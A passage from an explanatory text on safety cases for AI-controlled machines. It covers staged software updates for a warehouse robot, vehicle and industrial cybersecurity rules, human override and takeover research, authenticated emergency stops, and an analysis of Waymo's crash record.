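| Robots, at 100 hours each | Normal number of events | Withdraw at | Chance of withdrawing a version that is no worse | Chance of catching one that misses twice as many people |
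|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 5% | 37% |
| 10 | 10 | 17 | 3% | 78% |

Two robots are therefore enough to reveal a version that crashes on start-up, but not a moderate loss of accuracy. Even the stage with ten robots would probably not reveal the problem with version 4.2, because that version's total number of misses fell. A staged release can't replace the comparison on stored pictures.

Some events should lead the maker to withdraw a software version the first time they happen, including contact with a person, a failure to brake on the scanner's signal, a wireless stop that doesn't work, and a robot whose installed software doesn't match the maker's records. The maker should set these rules before the release, when nobody is under pressure to meet a delivery date. To withdraw a version, the maker stops offering it and sends the robots a command to return to the approved earlier one.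 Robots that are switched off or out of radio range won't receive the command, so the maker has to keep checking version reports until every robot is running the earlier version.

The Jeep records give a rough idea of what releasing an update in stages could achieve on the road. FCA US had received 235 records by 14 October, or about one for every 100 recalled vehicles. At that rate, a first group of 500 cars would have had a 99% chance of producing at least one complaint within days. The true rate could be higher or lower, because the records came from all markets, may count some owners twice and leave out owners who didn't complain. Somebody would also have had to connect a single complaint with the update. FCA US had received no warranty claims by then, so a maker that monitored only those claims would have missed the problem.

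Releasing updates in stages also leaves robots vulnerable until they receive the patch. Attackers can compare the old and new software to find the weakness, so the first release may make attacks on the remaining robots more likely. A small patch to the image decoder should therefore move through the stages in days, while a retrained detector could reasonably take weeks. The maker can do this only if it releases the two changes separately.

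### Duties on vehicle makers

UN Regulations 155 and 156 make much of this a legal duty in countries that apply them. Under both regulations, a public authority examines the maker's management processes as well as the vehicle design. The United States does not apply either regulation.

Regulation 155 requires makers to monitor vehicles for attacks and weaknesses after sale. They must act "within a reasonable timeframe" on those that need a response, but UNECE sets no number of days. Makers must also report at least once a year on what their monitoring found and whether their protections still work. The certificate for a maker's cybersecurity management lasts at most three years.

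UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires vehicle makers to record each software update's purpose, the functions it may affect, the conditions for installing it, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation. Makers must also have a process for judging whether earlier test results still cover the updated vehicle, a form of change-impact analysis. If installing an update during a journey could be unsafe, the vehicle must not be drivable until the installation ends.

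The regulation also introduced an identification number for software that affects an approved system, such as the brakes. UL's *Software Update Management System* explains that an inspector can use the number to check whether the software is approved. In November 2025 the UN's vehicle forum adopted an amended version of the regulation that updates the rules for these numbers, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*.

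The EU has phased in both regulations, and the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* gives the dates for ordinary production. Regulation 155 has applied to new designs of cars, buses and lorries since July 2022 and to existing designs since July 2024. Regulation 156 has applied since July 2022 to new designs whose makers send out updates that affect approved characteristics after registration, and since July 2024 to all new designs. In July 2026 it extended to every new complete vehicle from makers who send out such updates. Vehicles that another firm finishes, such as a van with a body built onto a bought-in chassis, follow in July 2029.

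The agency names ISO 24089, the 2023 standard for software update engineering in road vehicles, as the closest match to Regulation 156. The standard covers the maker's organisation, its servers, the vehicle, the update package and the campaign that delivers it. It gives engineers more detail on how to organise the work than the regulation does, but following it is not enough by itself to get approval.

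These duties produce useful evidence about how a maker handles updates, but they can't guarantee that the tests included the right conditions. A maker could record every required item for an update like the Jeep one and still miss the reset if no test drive reproduced the broken communication. *Analysis on Impact of SUMS(R156) Update on Functional Safety* describes many technical challenges in fitting an update system that follows Regulation 156 into the functional safety work of ISO 26262.

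Some duties for old vehicles are also unclear. Regulation 155 defines a post-production phase that lasts until the last vehicle of a type goes out of use. GlobalAutoRegs' *Request for guidance on vehicle compliance after the end of production* asks what the legal basis is for duties that continue after production ends, and which authority they concern. The answer could determine whether anyone still checks that a 20-year-old car receives patches.

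### Industrial plant and the Cyber Resilience Act

A chemical plant may run for a year or more between planned shutdowns, and restarting a controller in the middle of a process can be dangerous. IEC TR 62443-2-3 (2015), the patch management part of the industrial security series, therefore divides the work between the supplier and the plant's owner. The supplier tests a patch with its product and tells owners whether it approves the combination. The owner then tests the patch in its own conditions and decides whether and when to install it.

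While waiting for a shutdown to install a patch, the owner can close unnecessary connections or disable the vulnerable function. The safety case should record the weakness, the temporary protection and the date by which somebody must review them. Otherwise a three-month delay can become permanent unnoticed. A factory that uses robots could also test each release on one robot after working hours, under the factory's own lighting and on its own floor.

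The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts legal duties on the makers of most connected products, including industrial robots. It excludes road vehicles already covered by the EU's approval rules. The duty to report problems began on 11 September 2026 and also covers products already on sale. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

A maker that learns someone is exploiting a weakness in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The first two deadlines also apply to serious security incidents, but the final report is then due a month after the fuller notification. The reports go to the national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

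These deadlines apply to reporting, so the robot's maker doesn't have to release an untested patch within a day. It can report the weakness and tell its customers how to isolate the robots while it finishes the most important tests. But the Act requires makers to deal with weaknesses without delay, so a maker would have trouble defending six months of tests.

From December 2027, makers will also have to support a product with security updates for at least five years, unless it will be in use for less time. Each update must stay available for at least ten years, or until the support period ends if that is later. Makers must separate security updates from new functions where this is technically feasible. The same separation allowed the robot to return safely to 4.1.1. The Act generally favours automatic updates but doesn't call for them in industrial settings where they could interfere with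 operations.

### Changes agreed in advance

Retraining is predictable, so a maker and its assessor can agree beforehand which changes are acceptable and how to test them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, calls such an agreement a predetermined change control plan. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to authorise these plans, and the FDA published final guidance for AI-based devices in December 2024.

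In a plan, the maker describes the intended changes, explains how it will collect data and retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then release versions that follow the plan without another application, as long as the device keeps its intended use. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

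The robot's maker could agree a similar plan with its assessor, although the robot isn't a medical device. The plan might allow retraining on new pictures from approved factories, provided the camera and type of neural network stayed the same. It could require each version to miss no more than one walking or standing person in 2,000 and one crouching person in 20, and to respond as quickly as the version it replaces. Changes to the scanner, the top speed or the operational design domain would need a new review. Under these limits the maker could not release version 4.2, even though it misses fewer people in total.

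Agreeing the limits in advance makes it harder for the maker to excuse a bad result. The maker could still retrain until one version passes by luck, so the plan should also limit the number of attempts. An urgent security patch may fall outside the agreed changes. The maker could include a shorter procedure for patches that leave the detector and its settings untouched, but the Jeep update is a reason to test the drive and brakes even after those patches.

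## Human override

Human override means a person's ability to stop the system, take control of it or replace its decision. If a bad update gets past every check, the supervisor with the wireless stop is the last protection in the robot's safety case. Makers often claim all of these powers in one sentence about "human oversight", but each power needs different equipment and evidence.

### Four powers

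| Power | Who holds it at the factory | What follows | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | The supervisor, and anyone who can reach a button on the robot | The robot brakes and stays still until somebody resets it | The load tips over, or the robot blocks a fire exit |
| Taking over control | A technician with a hand controller | A person steers instead of the software | The technician can't see what is behind the load |
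| Rejecting a recommendation | The dispatcher, when software proposes a new route | The old route stays in force | The recommendation was right |
| Disabling the AI function | The shift manager | The robot runs at 0.5 metres a second under the scanner alone | Work piles up and people take risks to catch up |

Stopping a system can be dangerous. A car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway endangers the traffic behind it, and an operator who stops a reactor's cooling pump may cause an explosion. The safety case therefore has to identify the state the system enters after each kind of override and argue that this state is safe.

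The robot's stop needs a definition, because it could either cut the motor power at once or brake under control and then cut the power. An immediate cut is simpler, but a tall load may tip, and a robot whose brakes need power would coast. Controlled braking depends on a motor controller that an intruder may have altered. The maker could combine the two by using controlled braking and a separate timer that cuts the power and applies spring-loaded brakes after 1.5 seconds, whatever the controller does. Normal braking takes about 1.2 seconds, so the robot would usually stop before the timer runs out.

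### Rules for machines and AI systems

ISO 13850, the international standard on emergency stops for machinery, requires a stop that works at all times and takes priority over the machine's other functions. A person must be able to trigger it with a single action, and resetting the button must not restart the machine. The standard also treats the emergency stop as a supplement to guards and other protective devices, so a maker can't leave out a safety scanner on the grounds that a supervisor can press the stop button.

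The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, keeps the same principle that emergency stops are a back-up for other safeguards. They must halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating new risks. The regulation also has rules for autonomous mobile machinery, which would include the robot. A remote supervisor may stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position, but not drive it at will.

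Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers more of the four powers. Makers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that overseers can disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar control that halts it "in a safe state". Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

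The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the AI Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in the supply of water or electricity, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety laws. Road vehicles have separate approval rules. The robot's maker should check how the Act and the machinery rules divide the duties for its detector, because both deal with human control.

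CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners of operational technology to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved in the decision. They distinguish software that only gives advice from software that acts. A plant can pass advice through its existing change-approval procedure, which gives somebody time to reject it. Software that acts directly can make a problem worse before operators know about it, so the agencies suggest building in points where a person has to intervene, for example when a reading passes a safety threshold or a separate sensor disagrees.

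The agencies also want purchase contracts to specify when the operator can switch an AI feature on or off. Buyers can easily overlook this when the feature comes built into a controller. If the detector could be disabled only from the robot maker's offices, the shift manager could not switch it off, even if the manual said otherwise.

### Rules for vehicles

Three UN regulations give the person in the driving seat very different jobs.

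| Regulation | Person's job | If the person doesn't respond |
|---|---|---|
| 171, driver assistance | Supervise the road and the car all the time | Warnings, then a safe stop |
| 157, automated lane keeping | Take over when asked, but otherwise free to look away | A stop that normally begins no sooner than 10 seconds after the request |
| 185, automated driving (draft) | Take over when asked, or nothing at all, depending on the feature | The car brings itself to a lower-risk state |

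UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) gives the driver the most power to intervene. The driver must be able to override the system's steering by turning the wheel with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. Braking harder than the system cancels its speed control until the driver switches it back on, whereas pressing the accelerator overrides it only temporarily. The driver can switch the whole system off at any time, and no other automatic driving function may then take its place.

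The regulation also sets deadlines for warning a driver who looks away. At 130 kilometres an hour, a vehicle would travel the following distances during the slowest permitted sequence.

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must do by then | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Ask the driver to look at the road | 181 metres |
| 8 seconds | Repeat the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 289 metres |
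| 13 seconds | Tell the driver to take control at once | 469 metres |
| 18 seconds | Start a safe stop | 650 metres |

A driver who watches the road but lets go of the wheel can have up to 30 seconds before the car has to begin stopping, though manufacturers can set a shorter limit. Thirty seconds is reasonable if the driver has fallen ill on a clear road, but far too long if a lorry has stopped 200 metres ahead. In that case the car depends on its emergency braking, which the regulation also requires.

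In the original text, UNECE acknowledges that drivers are likely to supervise a system less as it gets better, and that monitoring can detect where a driver's eyes and hands are but can't directly detect whether the driver is thinking about the road. In January 2026 a UN working party endorsed wider rules that permit previously restricted features. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) criticised these rules for allowing risky technology.

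Regulation 157 applies to cars that steer, brake and accelerate by themselves on motorway-type roads. Because the driver may look away, the car has to keep driving while it waits for the driver to respond. At 130 kilometres an hour, it travels 361 metres in 10 seconds, so it has to detect the end of its operational design domain (ODD) well before reaching it. In a severe failure, the car may begin stopping sooner.

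Regulation 185 would cover cars that do all the driving within their operational design domain (ODD). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had adopted the regulation, but it isn't yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July. The draft becomes final unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

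Letting a person take over can be dangerous in a car that drives without supervision. If a passenger bumps the steering wheel while the software is passing a lorry, an immediate override could cause a crash. The draft requires safeguards against misuse, and Inside Global Tech (2026) gives the example of disabling the manual controls while the system is driving. This is almost the opposite of Regulation 171. Both rules are reasonable, because a supervising driver knows why she turned the wheel, whereas a sleeping passenger may move it by accident.

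The UN has also drafted a parallel global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States can choose to adopt. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that the draft separates features that need a "fallback user", a person who takes over on request, from features that don't. A car with a fallback user must check that the person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a safe and controlled state.

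Draft guidance suggested that features without a fallback user could meet a lower standard for stopping. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed correcting this, so that features with or without a fallback user aim to stop in a safe place that complies with traffic rules. The correction makes sense, since a car with nobody to take over needs a good stopping place at least as much as one with a fallback user. The UN's experts also amended the fallback requirements shortly before the June vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), so summaries of earlier drafts may be out of date.

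### How quickly people take over

Most of the evidence about takeovers comes from driving simulators. In a typical study, a volunteer reads or plays a game while the car drives itself, the car signals the volunteer to take over, and researchers time how long the volunteer takes to steer or brake.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of takeover time in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. The average was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, when they had no device in their hands, and when the request included a sound or vibration. They also responded faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. This suggests that takeover times are shorter in the laboratory than on the road, where a driver may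 not have had to take over for months.

Takeover times vary much more when the situation is not urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control of a simulated car at 70 miles an hour when nothing dangerous was happening. The car would have travelled about 800 metres during the slowest takeover, and under the 10-second rule in Regulation 157 it could already have been stopping. A maker who designs for the average takeover time would give many of these drivers too little time.

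Drivers may take the wheel before they can steer steadily. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane after the automation switched off. A study that measures only the time until the driver first moves the wheel would miss this delay. For a safety case, researchers should measure whether the driver avoids the obstacle, as well as how soon she responds.

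In a simulator, nobody can get hurt, the volunteers know the researchers will probably make something happen, and most sessions are short. Some of these conditions make people seem to react faster than they would in real operation, but the lack of danger may make them slower or more careless. The size of the net error isn't obvious.

The biggest difference from the robot's case is that these volunteers got a request to take over. When the robot's detector misses a person, it sends no request, so the supervisor has to notice the problem unaided. The volunteers' takeover times are therefore probably closer to the time she needs after noticing than to the whole delay.

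### Watching a machine that usually works

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published an experiment in which people watched a clock-like pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. The robot's supervisor has a harder task, because with the original detector and scanner settings she would see a reason to intervene only about once in 1,000 hours, when the detector misses somebody walking towards the robot.

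Reliable automation can make people worse at noticing its failures. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), using simulated flight tasks that kept people busy while an automatic system monitored the engines. People caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when it stayed constant. This result is relevant to the supervisor because she also has other work to do, although a factory aisle is very different from an instrument panel.

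Keeping drivers' eyes on the road does not ensure that they will override the automation when it fails. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) tested 76 drivers in real cars on a test track. The cars steered and braked very reliably, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Near the end, a stationary car or a bag appeared in the car's path and the automation did not respond. Twenty-one drivers, or 28%, hit the object while looking at it. With a sample this size, the true share could plausibly be between 19% and 39%.

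The drivers seem to have expected the car to deal with the object. UNECE says driver monitoring can't directly assess this kind of disengagement. A manufacturer could therefore show that its monitoring meets every deadline in Regulation 171 and still have little evidence that drivers will intervene. The experiment is more convincing than most simulator work because it used real cars, but people on a test track may still assume that somebody else has thought about safety.

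Plant operators can also lose the ability to use an override. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may misread its outputs. They suggest training operators to check an AI system's outputs against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or their own senses. False alarms distract operators from this work. A factory that intends to run without its AI detector in an emergency should practise doing so, perhaps for one shift a month.

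A plant can test how well operators use their power to reject recommendations by inserting some that are deliberately wrong, in a simulator or with the output disconnected. Suppose operators reject 12 of 20 wrong recommendations and 10% of the correct ones. If 2% of recommendations in normal service are wrong, then at the same rates they would reject 12 of the 20 wrong ones and 98 of the 980 correct ones in every 1,000. They would let eight errors through, and only 11% of their rejections would be justified. Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm an unnecessary rejection does, which is small if it delays a lubrication job by a day but may be greater if it keeps a pump running when it should stop.

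### Remote operators and delay

A remote operator sees video from the robot after a delay, and her commands also take time to reach it. If the video takes 0.3 seconds and a command takes 0.2 seconds, a robot moving at its full speed of 1.5 metres a second travels 0.75 metres between the camera recording something and her command taking effect, even if she reacts instantly. At 0.5 metres a second, it travels 0.25 metres.

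Delay also changes how people steer. In their review *Human Performance Issues and User Interface Design for Teleoperated Robots*, Chen, Haas and Barnes (2007) reported that once the delay exceeds about a second, operators tend to make a small movement, wait to see the result, and then make another. This can work for a slow robot arm, but not for driving in traffic, because other cars keep moving while the operator waits.

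One way to make communication delays less serious is to let the remote person advise but not drive. The French transport ministry's DGITM (2024) quotes the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, under which a "remote intervention operator" must not drive and the automated system must keep driving. For example, the operator might confirm that the car may pass a broken-down van, while the car still chooses its speed and brakes for pedestrians. A one-second delay then matters much less, as long as the car can wait safely for the answer.

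The UN's terms are less settled. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a proposal to define monitoring, assistance and intervention separately. According to the proposal, the draft of Regulation 185 mentions remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a suggestion to clarify that remote intervention means help with tactical decisions while the system continues to drive, as in the EU rules. Until the definitions are settled, a safety case should state exactly which commands a remote person can send, because "remote support" could mean anything from watching a screen to stopping the car.

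An operator also has to be available when the car asks, which she may not be if dozens of cars ask at once.

### The robot's time budget

The supervisor's stop needs time as well as a working button. Suppose she takes 2 seconds to notice that something is wrong and 1 second to decide, and the signal takes 0.3 seconds to take effect, including the brakes' own delay. These figures are invented, like the robot's others. At 1.5 metres a second the robot travels

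(2 + 1 + 0.3) × 1.5 = 4.95 metres

before it starts to slow down. Braking at 1.5 metres a second every second adds another 0.75 metres, for a total of 5.7.

If somebody is standing 3 metres away, the robot hits them at full speed after 2 seconds, just as the supervisor notices. For the robot to stop within 3 metres, the whole delay could be no longer than 1.5 seconds, which would leave her 1.2 seconds to notice and decide. A supervisor who was staring at the robot with her thumb on the button might manage this, but not for an entire shift. The maker therefore can't credit the override for this hazard at all.

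The distance changes a good deal with the situation.

| Robot's speed | Person | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres a second | Standing | 1.7 metres |
| 0.5 metres a second | Walking towards the robot at 1 metre a second | 5.4 metres |
| 1.5 metres a second | Standing | 5.7 metres |
| 1.5 metres a second | Walking towards the robot at 1 metre a second | 10 metres |
| 2 metres a second, after tampering | Standing | 7.9 metres |

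Slowing the robot helps the supervisor more than a faster radio would. Running at 0.5 metres a second shortens the distance by 4 metres for a person standing still, whereas a radio that saved a tenth of a second would shorten it by 15 centimetres. The supervisor's stop is therefore more useful than usual when the shift manager has disabled the detector and the robot is running slowly.

The maker shouldn't use average times for this calculation either. In timed trials with busy supervisors, one in 20 might take 6 seconds from the start of the problem to the start of braking. The robot would then need 9.75 metres to stop before reaching a person who is standing still. The trials should also begin without warning on an ordinary working day, since a supervisor who knows a trial is about to start will be watching.

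A dim aisle or a stack of pallets that hides a person from the camera may also hide them from the supervisor, a common cause that can defeat both protections. Claiming partial credit for the supervisor, for example by assuming that they prevent half of the collisions that the automatic protections miss, may therefore overstate the protection they add. An attacker can also create a common cause by hiding the problem. The Stuxnet malware, discovered in 2010, played back recordings of normal readings to operators at an Iranian enrichment plant while it damaged the centrifuges, so the operators had no visible reason to press their stop buttons.

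The override is still useful for problems that develop slowly or far from people. The supervisor can stop a robot that is swerving at the other end of an empty aisle, or one that has already scraped a rack. The safety case should therefore make a narrower claim, such as "the supervisor can stop a robot that is visibly misbehaving at least 12 metres from anyone", which the trials can support or refute. The scanner is needed to protect people closer than that.

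When nobody supervises a machine, engineers have to measure its own fallback instead of a person's reactions. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) argues that "controllability", the usual measure of whether a driver can prevent harm after a fault, doesn't fit a car without a driver. It proposes "transferability", the car's ability to switch safely to a fallback before the fault becomes dangerous.

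Under this proposal, engineers have to report the fallback's success rate together with the conditions, the type of fault, the traffic at that moment and the kind of stop the car attempted. They also record how long the car took to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach a lower-risk state, and where it ended up. The robot's maker could do the same by disconnecting the camera at different speeds and loads and checking that the robot slows to 0.5 metres a second. If it did so in all of 60 independent trials, the zero-failure bound would give a failure rate of up to 5% for a disconnected camera. That result would not cover a camera that freezes on its last picture, which is probably a worse fault.

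### Who is allowed to press stop

An override lets someone control the machine from outside, so an attacker may want to use it. In Poland, for example, saboteurs stopped trains using only the railway's own radio-stop command.

*A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications* (Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019), a report for the security company Trend Micro, examined wireless controls for cranes and similar machines from seven makers. It found that an attacker could record commands and replay them later. By replaying the emergency stop command repeatedly, the attacker could keep a machine from running.

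The obvious remedy, making people prove who they are, takes time. If the robot's supervisor had to spend 4 seconds typing a PIN before each stop, the robot would need 11.7 metres to stop instead of 5.7. She might also mistype the PIN, and a lockout after three wrong attempts would be even worse, as it would have been on the ship's engine control.

| Design | Added delay for a legitimate stop | What an intruder can still do |
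|---|---|---|
| Wireless stop without authentication | None | Halt the robot from anywhere in radio range |
| PIN before each stop | About 4 seconds, or 6 metres | Watch somebody type the PIN, or jam the radio so that no stop arrives |
| Handset paired at the start of the shift, with a code in every message | A few milliseconds | Steal the handset, or jam the radio |
| The same handset, with continuous permission to run | A few milliseconds, or up to 0.4 seconds if a stop message is lost | Halt the robot by jamming the radio |
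| Button on the robot, wired to the motor power | None, for someone beside the robot | Press it |

The best wireless design for this robot requires continuous permission to run. The handset sends a short authenticated message ten times a second, and the robot stops if it misses five in a row. The supervisor's button sends a stop message and also stops the permission messages. An intruder without the key can't forge permission to keep the robot running, and can't prevent a stop by jamming the signal, because jamming also makes the robot stop. The robot also stops if the handset's battery dies or its codes get out of sync with the robot's.

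Lost radio messages can cause false stops. If the radio loses 5% of messages at random, five in a row go missing about once in 94 hours. Stopping after three missing messages instead of five would save 0.2 seconds but cause about four false stops an hour, and workers would soon look for a way to bypass the system. Real losses come in bursts, for example when the robot passes behind a steel rack, so the maker has to measure them in the factory.

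The stop message may not need authentication in this design. Anyone who can send a forged stop by radio could jam the signal instead, so authenticating stop messages would add little protection, and a failed check could block a genuine stop. This reasoning applies only to a local radio. If the factory network could also carry stop messages, those messages would need authentication, because an intruder in another country could otherwise halt every robot at once.

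An attacker who can halt the robots can still do damage. Stopped robots may block a fire exit, so workers need a mechanical brake release to push them aside. Restarting a robot is more dangerous than stopping it, because a technician may have bent down in front of it. The maker should protect the restart command with a key at the robot, so that the person turning it can see that the floor is clear.

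Steering the robot by hand controller and disabling its detector should both require strong authentication, since a few seconds of delay rarely matter for either, provided that anyone can stop the robot first. The controller should leave the scanner active and keep the speed limit low, so that neither a clumsy technician nor an intruder with a stolen controller can drive the robot into someone at full speed. The log should record whether a person or the software gave each command, because after an accident investigators will need to know who was in control. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend giving AI systems their own identity in the logs, separate from those of human users and other machines.

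## Fleet records and incident investigations

Once machines are in service, their makers can count incidents, and outsiders can sometimes check the counts. Driverless taxis have the fullest public record of any machine controlled by learned components, and most of that record comes from Waymo.

### Waymo's crash record

The latest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers that Waymo lists is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), by the company's own researchers. It compares 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with human driving on the same types of road in the same places. Waymo had significantly fewer crashes that injured somebody, set off an airbag, or caused a suspected serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, with 96% fewer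 injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

On its website, Waymo applies the same method to newer data. These are the counts for 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Enough crashes to judge? |
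|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,020 | About 180 | Yes |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | About 440 | About 80 | Yes |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | Yes |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | Yes |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | Yes |
| Airbag fired in a head-on collision | 13 | 9 | No |
| Death alone | Not published separately | Not published separately | No |

The figures for human drivers come from police reports and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. The researchers give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes. They also raise the injury count for human drivers, because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes. They can't adjust for time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage in enough detail.

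These choices have a large effect on the claimed reduction in injury crashes. Waymo's injury rate is similar in San Francisco and Los Angeles, at 0.67 and 0.86 crashes per million miles. But the human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the claimed reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes from all operators between 2021 and 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (confidence interval 60% to 75%).

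The IIHS study found that human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco urban area. Waymo's correction for unreported injuries would raise this to about 1.9, still far below Waymo's benchmark of 6.71. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography, because IIHS counted the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets its cars use. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo had 76% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. However, the study is a preprint, and IIHS had to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

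Many driverless cars also have nobody inside to injure, which complicates the comparison. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering every operator, reports that somebody was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes above a set level of severity, and in 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers. Counting only the occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is on board, and that its airbag crashes have fallen about as much as its injury crashes. This is a good answer for the overall result, but it doesn't show how much safer a passenger is.

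The results for rarer outcomes are much less certain. In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but this estimate is based on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. No driverless car in the study was in a fatal crash, but Waymo would have had only about one at the human rate, so this is weak evidence of a lower fatality rate. Waymo's newer figures largely resolve the uncertainty about injured cyclists, but not about deaths.

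Comparisons based on small numbers are also easy to dispute. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo cars have a "significantly higher" rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's for-hire fleet. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says the claim is wrong. Waymo's whole record includes only about three serious crashes, so one more or one fewer would change its rate by about a third.

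A safety case also concerns the current software, while Waymo's totals combine data from every version. If a new version doubled the rate of serious crashes, it would still have about a one in three chance of driving 50 million miles without one. The whole fleet drove roughly that far in its latest quarter. Waymo therefore approves each release on other evidence and later uses its crash record to check that process. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) is similarly careful, and quotes the institute's president as calling the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

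### How the United States collects crash reports

Both comparisons use reports that companies have had to file since 2021. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers automated driving systems and driver assistance systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision. The order originally made operators of driverless cars report any physical contact. Since 16 June 2025, the threshold for property damage has been closer to the one police use. Many minor crashes therefore no longer appear, so a fall in the number of reports after that date doesn't by itself mean the cars have improved.

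The order also needs periodic approval from the White House budget office, because it makes companies supply information. NHTSA published its plans to renew the reporting in March 2026 and received 14 comments. In May, it requested a three-year reinstatement with lighter requirements in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), and took further comments until 25 June. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory reporting "essential" to the regulator's work. Jang's data include crashes up to August 2026, so companies were still filing reports over the summer.

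The reports are hard to use. Jang started with 3,773 filings about automated driving and ended with 2,450 separate crashes, partly because two companies often report the same crash. Companies also describe driverless cars differently. Waymo enters "none" as the driver, while Cruise, which General Motors owned, entered "remote". Counting only "none" gives 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined. Towing records can also mislead. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle in 159, even though the automated car was usually the one standing still. Operators tow a car that can't restart its automation, even if the damage is light.

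The operators also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify these descriptions and checked the results against other fields in the reports. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model's classification of the description matched in only seven. Among crashes whose reports named a police agency, the model classified 47% as too minor to report to the police, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police. The IIHS researchers judged severity from similar descriptions, so omissions could have made Waymo's record look somewhat better than it is.

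The largest gap is mileage, which companies don't have to report. Waymo publishes its own, but other operators publish little or none, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require mileage by month, place and type of operation, and to separate remote driving from remote advice. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that incident reports help find safety problems, but that comparing fleets also requires accounting for how much and where they drive.

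### Testing a safety case in service

A maker often can't tell from a crash count which part of the safety case was mistaken. A safety performance indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to one claim or assumption in the case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false or in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for makers to define such indicators, and Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University has done much to develop the idea.

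The robot's maker could use these, with invented thresholds.

| Claim or assumption | What the robots record | Investigate when |
|---|---|---|
| People walk towards the robot at 1 metre a second or less | Speed of approach, from the scanner | Anyone approaches faster |
| The robot stops from full speed within 1.05 metres | Length of every full stop | A stop takes longer |
| About 1% of the people it meets are crouching | Share of crouching people in a weekly sample of pictures | The share passes 2% |
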